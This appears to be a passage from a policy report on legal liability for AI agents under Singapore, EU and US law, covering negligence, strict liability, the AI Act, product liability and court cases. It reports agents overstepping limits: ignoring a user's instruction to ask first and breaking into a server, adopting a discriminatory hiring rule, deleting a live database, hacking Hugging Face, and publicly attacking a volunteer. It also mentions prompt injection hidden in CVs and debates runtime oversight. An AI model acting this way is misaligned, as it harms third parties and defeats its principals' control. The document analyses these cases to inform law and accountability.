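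**Alice** has a good defence. The group proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she gave a sensible instruction every time. If she had to stay up and watch the agent, there would be little point in having one. A better instruction might not have helped, because the agent disregarded the one it had. However, the main evidence that it disregarded the instruction is its own written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why it acted.

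Users may have to meet a higher standard in future. On 6 November 2026, Singapore's cyber and digital agencies advised people not to give agents their card details and warned that users may be liable for what their agents do, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*. Alice's document contained such details. But the advice is mainly meant to protect users from theft and unwanted purchases, so ignoring it is not obviously careless towards Z's other customers.

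**Z, the cloud host,** could be both a claimant and a defendant. It has the closest connection to the people whose files it stored, so they could more easily establish that it owed them a duty of care. They would probably fail to prove breach, because Z's security met the industry standard. Meeting that standard also helps Z's own claim, since a court could reduce its compensation if it had been careless. The group wondered whether companies like Z should take precautions specifically against agents, such as tests that only humans can pass, and thought that expectations might change as agents become more common.

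Z might not need to prove that Alice was negligent, because she is its customer and its terms may make her responsible for any software she connects to her account. In that case, Alice could have to pay even though she was careful. She would then have to try to recover the money from Y, whose own terms make her responsible for the agent.

### What the victims could recover

If a court found Y liable, the victims could recover the money they lost through identity theft. Each would have to prove the amount and show that the thief used data from this leak rather than an earlier one. Someone whose documents became public but who lost no money would probably recover nothing in negligence. Z could claim for repairs and for business lost during the extra downtime, but not for maintenance already under way.

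Some victims may also have a contract with Z, though it probably caps what they can claim. A person merely named in another customer's document has no such contract. Either might also have a claim under data protection law.

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Suppose a victim lost $4,000. To find out whether the fault was in the model's training, Y's design or Alice's prompt, the victim would need records from several companies and an expert to interpret them, which could easily cost more than the loss. The group's members disagreed about how unusual this is. Some thought courts could handle such cases as they do other complicated ones, while others thought the problem was far worse with AI because the cause may be impossible to find.

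The victims could also lose if every company had taken reasonable precautions. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even then. Nobody would have been negligent, so the victims would bear their own losses.

### Can the courts adapt?

Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents. They pointed to *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision by Singapore's highest court about two trading programs. Because of a technical fault, one program sold cryptocurrency to the other's owner at about 250 times the market rate. A trader can lose such a bargain if they knew the other side was making a mistake. Since programs don't know anything in the legal sense, the majority of the judges asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when writing the code. The programmer had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked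 whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price was genuine.

The majority's test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered, in which case the programmer's knowledge reveals little. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but makes it harder for traders to know which deals will stand. Stock exchanges reduce that uncertainty with numerical thresholds, which a price 250 times too high would easily exceed.

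### Strict liability and its limits

The most far-reaching reform the group discussed is strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it was not at fault. The developer, the builder and the deployer could share this liability. A victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. To spare victims a long wait, the law could name one company to pay first, chosen because it has the money or is closest to the victim. The group expected this choice to be difficult.

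Strict liability would spare the people whose data leaked their main problem, which is tracing the fault through three companies' systems. It might also make users more confident and encourage builders to give agents narrower tasks.

Opponents in the group replied that the law has traditionally reserved strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products, where the possible damage is easier to foresee. A general-purpose agent could cause losses almost anywhere, they argued, so strict liability might keep companies out of the market. They also feared that users would become careless, and that companies that test their agents would be no better off than those that don't. GovTech's technology chief goes further, arguing in The Business Times that companies would lose the incentive to test properly.

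That last argument is mistaken, at least for a company that can afford to pay. Suppose testing costs Y $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million break-in from 5% to 1%. Under strict liability, testing saves Y an average of $80,000 a year in compensation, which is more than it costs. Under negligence, if victims can prove fault only one time in ten, Y expects to pay $10,000 a year if it doesn't test, so it has no financial reason to do so. The worry about open-ended losses is more serious, because a company may be unable to buy insurance against a single incident large enough to bankrupt it.

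The group therefore considered narrower versions, but several of them would exclude some or all of the victims in its own example:

| Limit on strict liability | Likely effect in Alice's case |
|---|---|
| Only high-risk uses | No strict liability, since booking a class is an ordinary task |
| Only losses within one "hop" of the agent | Z is covered, but probably not the people whose data it stored |
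| A maximum amount | Everyone is covered, but a large leak could exhaust the money |
| Only services sold to consumers | Everyone may be covered, but not if Alice's employer had supplied the agent |

### Presumptions and fixed duties

A presumption would keep the requirement of fault but make it easier to prove. For example, a court could presume that Y had been careless unless Y produced its test results and logs. This would put the burden on the company that has the evidence. Unlike strict liability, it would let a careful company avoid paying, so it wouldn't help victims when everyone had been careful. The group also suggested compulsory record-keeping and a faster, simpler procedure for consumer disputes, but wanted more study of whether such measures would work.

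Another option is to set each party's duties in advance. Developers could be responsible for general dangers, such as a model that ignores instructions, and deployers for risks specific to their use. Companies would know what to prepare for, and courts would have a clearer standard. But some members thought this would require too little of developers, who have the most control over the model. The division is also harder to apply when one company has several roles or the damage comes from a combination of parts that nobody tested together.

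Unless the law stops them, companies will use contracts to pass the risk down the chain to the user. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already restricts some disclaimers, and the group asked whether AI agents require further restrictions. It also wanted warnings that ordinary users can understand. A warning that "the agent may act unexpectedly" is too vague to help Alice, but if she were told that it sometimes ignores requests to ask before acting, she might decide not to leave it running overnight.

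Commentators have mostly welcomed the paper as a start. The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), counts IMDA among the first regulators to attempt a serious answer. PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* compares the paper with a finding by British regulators that liability spreads along the chain in ways no single set of rules can resolve.

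In November the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in which anyone could check an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but not yet the registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The government will first work with industry and see whether one is needed. Its technology agency is already building an internal register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. A registry would help a shop check an agent that tries to buy something, but it would be less useful to Z, because an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to identify itself.

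## The European Union: reporting duties and liability for defective software

Singapore's group discussed what duties the law might give each company in the chain. The European Union has already written many such duties into law. Its AI Act (2024) regulates companies that make or use AI systems and lets authorities fine them. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws. These include a new Product Liability Directive that covers software released from 9 December 2026, though an agent that breaks a limit can fall outside both the Act and the Directive.

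### How a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must manage the risks, document the system and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, have competent people oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

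Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A deployer can easily change an agent's purpose by accident. An employer that tells a general office AI assistant to sort job applications may have become the provider of a recruitment system.

The original vendor then has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the vendor to provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the employer with all the provider's duties but little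 of the information it needs to meet them.

The employer might still rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. The only exemption is for free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. But a small employer can't easily make a large developer sign such an agreement.

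### A recruitment agent with a fourth criterion

Suppose a German logistics company uses a vendor's recruitment agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The agent may reject people only for lacking a forklift licence, lacking the right to work in Germany, or being unable to work nights. Every night, software checks each rejected application against these three requirements. One night it finds 340 rejected people who met all three. The company had rarely hired anyone with a long career gap, and the agent had started rejecting everyone with a gap of more than a year.

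Once the high-risk rules apply, the breach would go through these steps:

1. **The employer's overseer stops the agent.** Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can override its decisions and interrupt it. Article 26 requires the employer to give this job to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.
2. **The employer suspends use and reports the risk.** It must do so if it has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It informs the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay.
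3. **The employer reports any serious incident.** It must immediately tell the vendor first, then the authority.
4. **The vendor reports the serious incident to the authority.** It must do this as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the employer learns of the incident.
5. **The vendor investigates and corrects the fault.** It may not alter the agent in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authority.
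6. **The authority acts within seven days.** It also informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The time limits in the last three steps come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The vendor normally has 15 days to report, but only ten if somebody dies and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. The two-day limit could apply if the logistics company recruits across Europe.

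Whether the 340 rejections are a serious incident depends on the harm they caused, regardless of whether the agent exceeded its limits. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Childcare makes women more likely than men to have career gaps, so the agent's rule may be indirect sex discrimination, and the employer would struggle to justify the rule because it never adopted it.

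If the agent had instead rejected everyone whose CV was longer than two pages, it would have exceeded its mandate just as clearly, but probably without causing a serious incident. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance treats unexpected behaviour as a possible malfunction. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

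None of these steps requires anyone to tell the 340 applicants about the error. The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but has little reason to ask without knowing that something went wrong.

### Which duties already apply

Most of this procedure is not yet in force. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, as the National Law Review notes, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

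The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

An agent that is already on the market by then remains exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, which gives vendors a reason to release products early. The exemption may not last long, because vendors often replace an agent's underlying AI model, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change.

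In December 2026, these are the main EU rules that could bear on the recruitment agent:

| Duty | Who has it | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Not to leave significant decisions entirely to software, with limited exceptions | Employer | 2018, under data protection law |
| Not to discriminate | Employer | The 2000s, under national laws based on EU directives |
| To support staff's understanding of AI | Vendor and employer | February 2025; the Omnibus softened this duty |
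| To design the agent so that applicants know they are dealing with AI | Vendor | 2 August 2026 |
| To report exploited security flaws and severe security incidents | Vendor | 11 September 2026 |

For now, data protection and equality law give the employer its main legal reasons to stop the agent and review the rejections. Neither sets a deadline for reporting the rejections. Data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting leaks and losses of personal data, but a wrong decision based on correctly stored data does not clearly count as a leak or a loss.

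The security duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The duty might apply if an applicant hid instructions in a CV to make the agent reject everyone else, but it wouldn't apply if the agent adopted a bad rule without any attack.

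### Separate rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

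A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the largest Western developers have signed, sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

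The five-day limit might apply to a European version of the Medicare break-in, in which OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the intrusion. But the developer would have to warn the AI Office, not the agency with the open server. Even that duty might not apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before their release.

Under the Omnibus, the vendor in the recruitment case would report a serious incident to the AI Office if it developed both the agent and its model, and to the national authority if it bought the model from another developer.

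### Agents outside the definitions

Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by what they can access. The coding agent at PocketOS was able to delete a live database that car rental firms depended on, but programming isn't a listed use, and neither is buying dental supplies. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only as an example of an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

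A duty to report every broken limit would overwhelm the authorities, and a company with a $500 spending limit would have to report more often than a company with no limit. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of reporting is to give early warning of harmful patterns. If the nightly check had caught the recruitment agent after one wrong rejection, and the employer had reversed that decision before the applicant heard of it, there would probably have been no serious incident to report, even though other employers might be using the same agent.

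The Act already contains a possible remedy for high-risk systems. Providers will have to collect data on how their systems perform after release, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to count how often their systems exceed their limits, so that authorities could look for patterns. Coding and purchasing agents would still not be covered.

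It can also be hard to find a deployer. In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) describe an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a free software project, in February 2026. When a volunteer rejected the code because the project bans autonomous contributors, the agent published a blog post attacking him. They argue that the Act can't assign responsibility if the deployer is an agent with no legal standing. But the Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation, so an agent can't be one. A more practical gap is that the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody has a deployer's duties if a hobbyist runs such an agent at home.

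### Must oversight cover every action?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system but, as Manita and Amari point out, not that they show they understood what they approved. LLVM, another free software project, is stricter and requires contributors who use AI to be able to answer a reviewer's questions about the code without asking the AI. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could have refused them, so the ability to refuse is a weak standard on its own.

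Henri Sirkkavaara argues in *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on an EU discussion forum, that companies must show oversight of each consequential action an agent takes. The system would keep a tamper-evident record of each decision, the reason for it and the level of certainty. A risk score of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.45 calls for a different response from one with a range of 0.15 to 0.85. Sirkkavaara has an interest in this argument because he promotes a tool that produces such records.

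Remy Wehrung replied on the forum that the more important question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. He warned that checking everything could amount to permanent suspicion, and compared AI with banking, where regulators don't review every keystroke. Sirkkavaara answered that banks automatically score every transaction and send only a few to a person. He argued that without records of what the agent did, outsiders have to take the deployer's word that the agent's permissions were sensible.

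The Act doesn't settle the disagreement, because it requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but not a recorded decision before every action. Sirkkavaara has the stronger argument in the case of the recruitment agent, since each rejection affects a person and the employer needs the reason for each one to find and reverse mistakes. That argument is much weaker for the thousands of web pages an agent may read. Wehrung's question about permissions matters more when an action can't be reversed, such as deleting data that a log can't restore.

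### Software as a product

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people a claim to compensation, which the AI Act does not. The claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, which is the main difficulty in a negligence claim. The directive covers only certain kinds of loss.

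Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however customers receive it, including as a cloud service, and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it.

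The claimant can sue the manufacturer of the agent and, if a component such as the AI model was defective, usually the component's manufacturer too. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. For products from outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. Shops and online platforms can be liable if they fail to name a responsible company within a month. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) also lists companies that sell the product under their own brand or substantially modify it. The directive does not make a company liable for merely using an agent, so it gives no claim against the clinic's bookkeeping company.

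A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning, its cybersecurity and its updates. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The vendor of Alice's booking assistant in the Singapore example could therefore not avoid liability just by arguing that nobody had predicted the break-in.

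A broken limit would be useful evidence of a defect, especially if the vendor had advertised that its software would enforce the limit. It wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent that overspends by a cent isn't unsafe. An agent might also be unsafe while staying within a badly chosen limit.

Manufacturers usually escape liability if the defect arose after they released the product. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing security update within their control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. A manufacturer also cannot use its contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not limit such a claim.

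### Losses that don't count

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. Only people can claim, not companies. Property used only for work is excluded. Data is excluded if it is used for work at all, which is a wider exclusion than Eversheds Sutherland suggest. If an agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files used for both.

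Financial losses count only if they follow from one of these kinds of damage. Most of the breaches described so far would therefore fall outside the directive:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos, which cost €600 to recover | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Changes a patient's medicine order, and the patient falls ill | Yes, if the agent was defective |
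| Pays $138 for shoes when the limit was $120 | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Wrongly rejects 340 job applicants | No, discrimination and a missed job don't count by themselves |
| Deletes PocketOS's database | No, a company can't claim, and the data was for business |
| Exposes files that thieves use to steal money | No, the loss is purely financial |

The rejected applicants would have to use discrimination law, which already makes their claim easier to prove. Once they present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show there was none. An applicant rejected for a long CV would have no such help and probably no claim, since employers are generally free to reject people for poor reasons.

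These exclusions limit the manufacturer's risk, since a defective agent could cause small financial losses to millions of people. Businesses can protect themselves through insurance or negotiated contracts. But agents mostly handle money, records and accounts, so strict liability will probably help few of the people they harm.

### Getting the evidence

Someone whose photos disappeared can't normally see the vendor's logs. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The manufacturer may also have to organise the material so others can understand it, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

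Courts must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

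The Omnibus weakens one of these routes for now because it delays the AI Act's oversight and logging requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, a high-risk system that lacks the required oversight or logs could arguably trigger the presumption about safety requirements.

Germany's new act allows broader disclosure than the directive. Courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to produce evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that third parties may withhold their own trade secrets, and that their refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer. Such orders could still help a claimant when the agent's vendor has few logs because another company hosts the model.

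### Which countries are ready

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 around August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. As of 4 December, Ireland had still not published a draft, according to Matheson, and Austria had no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

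The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an injured person normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. An Austrian whose new agent deletes the family photos in January may have to rely on the old law, or sue the Austrian state for implementing the directive late.

The old rules also continue to apply to products released before 9 December. An agent that a vendor updates every week doesn't have one obvious release date. Under the directive, a substantial modification counts as a new release, but routine updates don't, so courts may have to decide which update brought an agent under the new rules.

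### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for losses outside product liability. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

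In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's governments and Parliament. Supporters of the withdrawal, including business groups, thought that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and that a third set of rules would add costs before anyone knew how the first two worked. Critics, including Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that victims would face different national rules and would struggle to prove what had happened inside an AI system.

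The proposal would have filled only part of the gap that critics rightly identify. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't have applied to a coding or shopping agent. For those agents, courts could have presumed causation only if they considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The proposal also let each country decide which losses to compensate. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so a German victim of identity theft might have proved causation and still recovered nothing.

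Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the responsible company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if this endangers life or safety. Someone who suffers a financial loss caused by an AI agent may now find it easier to prove their case in Italy than in Germany.

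## North America: court rulings and the AI Agent Accountability Act

The United States has no federal statute on who is liable for what an AI agent does, so judges have to apply older law. They mainly use agency law, which governs people who act for others, and anti-hacking laws. Both were developed for people, who can accept instructions and intend a result.

### Authority to act for someone else

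In agency law, the person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. What the agent does can bind the principal in three ways:

- **Actual authority.** The principal's words or conduct gave the agent good reason to think the act was allowed. A clerk whose clinic lets her spend up to $500 has actual authority for a $480 order, but not for a $740 pump.
- **Apparent authority.** The principal led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. If the clinic has paid for five of the clerk's $700 orders without complaint, the supplier may be able to hold it to the sixth, whatever the clinic told her in private.
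- **Ratification.** The principal accepts the act afterwards, knowing the important facts. A clinic that learns the price and installs the pump has ratified the purchase, and can't then refuse to pay.

A clerk who exceeds her actual authority can be liable for the result. The clinic can claim its loss from her if the purchase still binds it, and the supplier can usually claim its own loss if the purchase doesn't.

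This works less well when software replaces the clerk. Agency requires both sides to consent, and a program can't consent or pay compensation. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person using it.

A contract made by an AI agent often has the same outcome as one made by a clerk. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation. If the shop had no reason to suspect that the purchase was unauthorised, it can probably hold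 the customer to it.

Dickinson Wright concludes that the instrument rule works against companies, because they can't claim that their agent acted on its own. That seems right for contracts, but the rule may help companies when an agent harms someone the company has no contract with. An employer generally has to pay if an employee carelessly harms someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, whereas a tool's owner usually pays only if they were careless. If the agent is a tool, the bakery whose account it debited has to identify a person or company that was at fault.

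The dental clinic is in a better position than the bakery. Its bookkeeping company is a legal person that agreed to buy supplies within a limit, so the company can be the clinic's agent even though its software can't. If the software spends $740, the clinic can argue that the company exceeded its authority.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page explaining that Air Canada didn't give this reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his request.

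In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

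The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been careless, so it didn't hold that a company must pay for everything its chatbot writes. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result, which is plausible where a customer relied on a company's answer. Such a ruling would help the bakery less, because the bakery never relied on anything the agent told it.

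### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denied this and argued that the employers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main part of the case go ahead. US discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the job of screening and rejecting applicants to Workday. The alleged agent was the company, so the judge didn't have to decide whether software can be an agent.

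In May 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling established that Workday had discriminated. In November 2026, Dickinson Wright still described the case as one that the court had allowed to proceed.

In the United States, this theory might let the 340 applicants rejected by the German logistics company's agent sue the agent's vendor directly. The vendor would be more exposed to liability than a company selling spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet only applies the employer's own criteria. But the theory depends on discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it doesn't help someone whose database an AI agent has deleted.

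### Amazon's ban and the customer's permission

An agent can stay within the limits its user sets and still break limits set by someone else. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional shopping agent, the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the release. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

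Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set that order aside.

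The reasoning in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depends on how the Assistant works. According to the opinion, the browser runs on the user's computer, and the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On these facts, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

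The judges also relied on a rule that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to shop could be guilty of helping Perplexity break in, which Congress probably did not want.

In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result. Power Ventures' service sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts, even after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as holding that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. But the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, while in the Perplexity case access was the disputed point.

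Amazon's ban still applies after this ruling, but Amazon has to enforce it differently. The judges noted that it can regulate access through its terms of service for users. For example, it could close the account of a customer who sends an agent, though few retailers want to penalize customers for making purchases. Users can let an agent use their account and money, but only Amazon can make an exception to its rules.

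There are reasons not to let the platform make the final decision. Amazon sells AI agents of its own, and the judges thought banning the Assistant would limit consumers' choice. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, considers the ruling legally and technically correct. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor".

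The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) or whether more control over the Assistant would count as access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. An agent that runs its browser on the vendor's servers might therefore fall under the Power Ventures rule, although the customer would notice no difference.

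### A hacking law that depends on intent

The Hugging Face case involved no separate user to whom a court could attribute the access, but the word "intentionally" is still an obstacle. Someone who tells an agent to break into a rival's database can commit the crime by using the agent as a tool, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the break-in.

The CFAA contains an offence of recklessly causing damage. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. For this offence, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the entry must be intentional. A company that carelessly deploys an agent doesn't obviously intend the entry.

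Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in such cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he considered state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices a better basis for civil claims. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) likewise found that existing law might offer no clear answer.

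The plaintiffs in two lawsuits against OpenAI are trying to get around the problem. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relies partly on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. The word "causes" could cover a company that runs agents, but the nonprofit would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. In its defence, OpenAI cites its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model.

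Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, the state relies on consumer protection law, which lets it challenge how OpenAI describes and sells its products without having to prove that anyone meant to hack. Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

### What the bill would change

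On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would create separate standards for the companies that operate agents and the companies that develop them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes them as follows:

- **Operators** would come under provisions of the CFAA if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
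- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The important change for operators concerns knowledge and intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company knowingly ran the agent, which is usually easy, but would no longer have to prove that the company intended the agent to break in.

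It is less clear whether the agent or its user has to be reckless. MeriTalk describes it as the agent, but software doesn't consciously ignore risks in the sense criminal law normally requires. A court might then have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which is weak evidence. Hawley's own description makes more sense. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

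Developers would face a lower threshold, because "had reason to know" covers a company that never checked. One clear advantage is that a developer couldn't escape liability by not testing its models. The lower threshold would make little difference for the largest developers. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to break into software when those models attacked Hugging Face, so it could hardly claim not to know about that ability. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

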